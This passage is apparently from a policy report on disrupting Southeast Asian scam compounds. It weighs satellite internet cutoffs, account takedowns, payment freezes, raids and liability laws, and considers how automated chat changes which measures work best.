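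The dishes have to be cut off one by one, because shutting down the country's largest provider would disconnect many people who have nothing to do with scams. Captives could also lose the short, monitored phone calls that some companies allow, which may be their only contact with their families.

The companies that carry internet traffic have less control. The Associated Press analysed more than 200,000 connections from devices at four compounds in Myanmar and found that American-registered companies carried one in five, so most of the connections would continue if only those companies acted. The companies also say they can't see the content they carry, which protects everyone's privacy. But they can investigate an address that someone else has traced to a compound without reading any content, and several took action after the reporters contacted them.

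### Social media and messaging accounts

Compounds reach most of their victims through a few large platforms, which can close accounts without a court order. In May 2026, the Scam Center Strike Force, a US government unit that targets these operations, held four days of meetings in Washington with technology companies and police from five other countries. Investigators supplied leads on targets in Southeast Asia, and the companies then searched their own systems and acted voluntarily.

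The IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026) reports that the exercise disrupted criminal activity on more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts. Meta's *Leading Tech Companies and Law Enforcement Join Forces* (2026) gives the same number for Facebook and Instagram accounts, pages and groups, plus about 20,000 Microsoft accounts. The IRS announcement reports seven arrests in Thailand and Meta's reports 63, perhaps because Meta counted over a longer period.

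The number of accounts removed is a poor measure of the damage to scammers. If each had cost $70, the low end of what scammers pay for an ID to set up a profile, replacing them all would cost $98 million. If most were unused spares worth $1 each, it would cost $1.4 million. Neither announcement says how many of the accounts scammers were using to talk to victims or how soon new ones appeared. Meta had already removed 2 million accounts linked to scam syndicates in the year to November 2024, so scammers were evidently not running out of accounts.

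Platforms could make replacement slower. Pulitzer Center's *Inside a Romance Scam Compound* (2025) describes how Gavesh, the former tourism worker, received a batch of phones and set up dozens of profiles with other people's photos. Most of his team used eight to ten phones each. Experts told the reporters that such accounts are fairly easy to spot because they send the same lines to everyone and stay on dating apps for eight hours a day. But Fangzhou Wang, who studies romance scams at the University of Texas at Arlington, got a profile past Tinder's verification using a dog's picture and the bio "I am a dog". Tinder's owner, Match Group, said it uses its own AI tools to identify scammers' messages.

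Chatbots can word every message differently, which makes repeated wording a less useful warning sign, but they don't hide that 40 profiles run on the same ten phones. Platforms therefore have more to gain from looking for links between accounts than from searching for known scripts.

Stricter checks cost the platforms money. Manantan cites a survey in which 75% of Asia-Pacific organisations said that tighter fraud controls had reduced the share of customers who completed a purchase. Identity checks also put off people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone hiding from a violent former partner. WhatsApp can't read its users' encrypted messages, and weakening the encryption to catch scammers would expose everyone else's messages. But the company can still act on users' reports and on accounts that message unusually large numbers of strangers.

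The same platforms carry the job advertisements that draw people into the compounds. Anti-trafficking groups told Pulitzer Center that these advertisements follow templates and that the groups regularly report them to Meta, yet new ones keep appearing. Removing the advertisements quickly would be one of the few measures that protect workers before they are locked up.

### Payments and laundering

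A victim of romance baiting typically buys cryptocurrency and sends it to a wallet that the scammers control. The scammers move it on immediately, as the researcher Jason Tower explains in Marketplace's *Inside a Cambodian cyber scam compound* (2026), so the best time to stop a payment is before it leaves the victim's bank or exchange. Malaysia, Singapore and the Philippines have introduced schemes for freezing accounts so that banks can halt suspicious transfers in time. Some of the transfers they halt will be legitimate, such as payments for a car or to help a relative, and some victims will insist on paying anyway because they trust the scammer more than the bank.

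Freezing money after it is stolen has recovered a small part of it. During the May exercise, companies froze $3.8 million in cryptocurrency. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and at that rate the frozen money equals less than five hours of losses.

The Strike Force's longer investigations have reached more money. The Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* reports that the Strike Force had restrained $700 million, which the owners can't move while the courts decide what happens to it. The total had reached about $938 million by September 2026, according to the department's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026).

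*Inside Operation Blackout* (DiMella, 2026) reports a far larger figure from the FBI, which says its campaign against the compounds has seized roughly $17 billion. Most of that is probably the bitcoin that US prosecutors moved to confiscate from Chen Zhi, an alleged compound owner, in October 2025, when it was worth about $15 billion. If so, that one case accounts for more money than all the smaller seizures combined.

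The first Justice Department announcement also included the seizure of 503 scam websites. A worker in Sihanoukville had heard that a copy of a site cost about $200, and at that price replacing them all would cost about $100,000. The seizures may have done more good by interrupting victims who were about to send another payment, but nobody has published a count of those victims.

### Raids and relocation

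The Jin Zi Hui compound in south-east Cambodia looks like an office park, with restaurants and basketball courts. A handwritten note in its offices advised scammers to imagine a life with the victim that included a yard, a cat and a daughter. The workers left in early 2026, and by the time a Marketplace reporter visited, officials had sealed more than 3,700 computers and 11,000 mobile phones in one of the buildings.

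Losing that much equipment must have been expensive. But Jacob Sims, a researcher at Harvard's Asia Center, told Marketplace that few of the syndicates or the Cambodian elites have faced consequences, so the operations can move to smaller sites. Others have moved abroad, including to Sri Lanka.

Myanmar has seen the same pattern. The Associated Press reported that at least 25 new compounds went up between autumn 2025 and mid-2026, about three a month. They were built away from the Thai border, where Thailand has the most influence. The construction shows that the owners still had money and expected to stay in business, but satellite images of new buildings can't show how many people work there, so the count isn't evidence that the industry recovered completely.

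American investigators have started to follow the companies to Africa. In 2026 the Strike Force sent a team to Madagascar, where it helped local police close 13 Chinese-run compounds. Police arrested dozens of alleged leaders, and the authorities quickly sent them back to China, according to Reddick. In October the Strike Force announced charges against scammers based in Africa, as Alaska Native News' *Scam Center Strike Force Expands Reach to Target Global Crime Syndicates* (2026) reports.

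A badly planned raid does much of its harm to workers. A company that expects a raid can move or sell its captives, or leave them stranded. Police may also treat trafficked workers as criminals. A raid does less harm when interviewers, shelter and travel documents are arranged beforehand, but this takes money. The Pulitzer Center reported in 2025 that the US government was withdrawing support from organisations that study the scams and help their victims.

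Raids are still worth doing because they free captives and produce evidence, even when the company reopens elsewhere. They are more likely to reduce fraud if police also arrest the owners and seize their money. Tudou closed after the fall of Chen Zhi, whereas Telegram's bans had only moved customers from one market to another.

### Laws that make companies pay

Most of what American companies do against scammers is voluntary. "Right now the cost of facilitating scamming is zero," the telecommunications researcher Sascha Meinrath told the Associated Press. In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an accord against online scams, but Manantan questions how anyone will hold AI companies to such commitments. Britain, the EU, Australia and Singapore have rules that can make companies pay when they do too little to stop scams.

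Britain put much of the cost of scams on banks. Under rules that took effect in October 2024, a customer who is tricked into sending money to somebody else's British account can usually get back up to £85,000, and the receiving bank pays half. The rules cover many romance scams but not the compounds' usual method, in which the victim first moves money to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and then sends it to the scammer. Britain's Online Safety Act also requires platforms to tackle fraudulent content, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

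Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which began in December 2024, makes a bank or telecoms company cover a victim's loss if it neglected certain duties, such as sending transaction alerts. The framework covers phishing but not romance baiting, in which victims make the payments themselves.

Australia's approach is broader. Its Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines of around A$50 million for serious failures. The framework was designed for banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms, but its duties apply to an industry only after the government designates it.

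EU negotiators agreed on new payment rules in November 2025. Banks would have to refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. A platform would have to repay the bank if it knew about the fraudulent content and left it online. The second rule matters more for disrupting compounds because it gives social media companies a financial reason to act on warnings.

China has drafted a law aimed at those who supply cybercriminals. It could reach people who write scam software suites or sell accounts in bulk, if they live or have assets in China.

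Refunds move the loss from the victim to a bank. They reduce what scammers earn only if banks respond by stopping more scam payments. To measure that effect, a regulator would have to track how much money reaches scammers as well as how much victims get back, and check whether scammers had moved to countries with weaker rules. Making banks liable also inconveniences honest customers, because a bank that pays for every mistake will block more legitimate payments.

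### How AI changes the choice of targets

As software takes over more of the chat, the limit on a scam company moves from its workers to its accounts. Suppose a company has 100 workers, each of whom can court 100 people a month, and enough accounts to reach 20,000 people. These numbers are invented, and the second column assumes that software can chat with everyone the accounts can reach:

| People the company can court in a month | Workers do the chatting | Software does the chatting |
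|---|---|---|
| No action | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| A raid frees half the workers | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Platforms halve the number of people its accounts can reach | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With human workers, the raid halves the company's reach and the account bans have no effect, because the company had more accounts than it needed. With software, these effects are reversed. Real companies will fall somewhere in between, and they can also lose equipment and managers in a raid. But a platform that has gained little from closing accounts so far may gain much more once software makes chat cheap.

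The same reasoning applies, less neatly, to the rest of the chain:

| Target | Number of suppliers | How quickly operations recovered | Who bears the cost of acting | Importance as chat needs fewer people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool vendors | Many | Rivals already on sale | Honest exporters who use the tools | Higher, but still easy to replace |
| Guarantee marketplaces | Dozens, mostly dependent on Telegram and Tether | Days to weeks in 2025 | Telegram, Tether and wrongly frozen traders | Higher |
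| Satellite internet | One main provider in Myanmar | Many new compounds online within months | Starlink and ordinary users | Lower |
| Social media and messaging accounts | A few large platforms | Unknown | Platforms and wrongly banned users | Much higher |
| Payments | Many banks and exchanges, one main stablecoin | Scammers move money immediately | Banks and delayed customers | Still essential |
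| Compounds | Hundreds of sites | About three new sites a month in Myanmar | Police, aid groups and captives | Lower for fraud, unchanged for captives |

Marketplaces would matter more because a small team in an apartment has to buy things that a large compound can provide for itself, such as accounts, software and money laundering. Satellite links would matter less because an AI agent can run on a rented server in any country, which would make hosting companies more important. Some hosting companies already take part in disruption efforts, and the May exercise included shutting down servers linked to scam networks.

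Scammers need to collect payments whether people or AI do the chatting, but those payments may become harder to police. A bank has a fair chance of noticing when a retired customer sends $100,000 to a cryptocurrency exchange for the first time. The half-automated dating service in Cambodia apparently took a few hundred dollars from each victim, and a payment of that size looks like ordinary shopping. If automated chat leads to more small thefts, checks on individual transfers will catch less. It would then be more useful to trace many small payments to the same few wallets, and to have an issuer willing to freeze those wallets.
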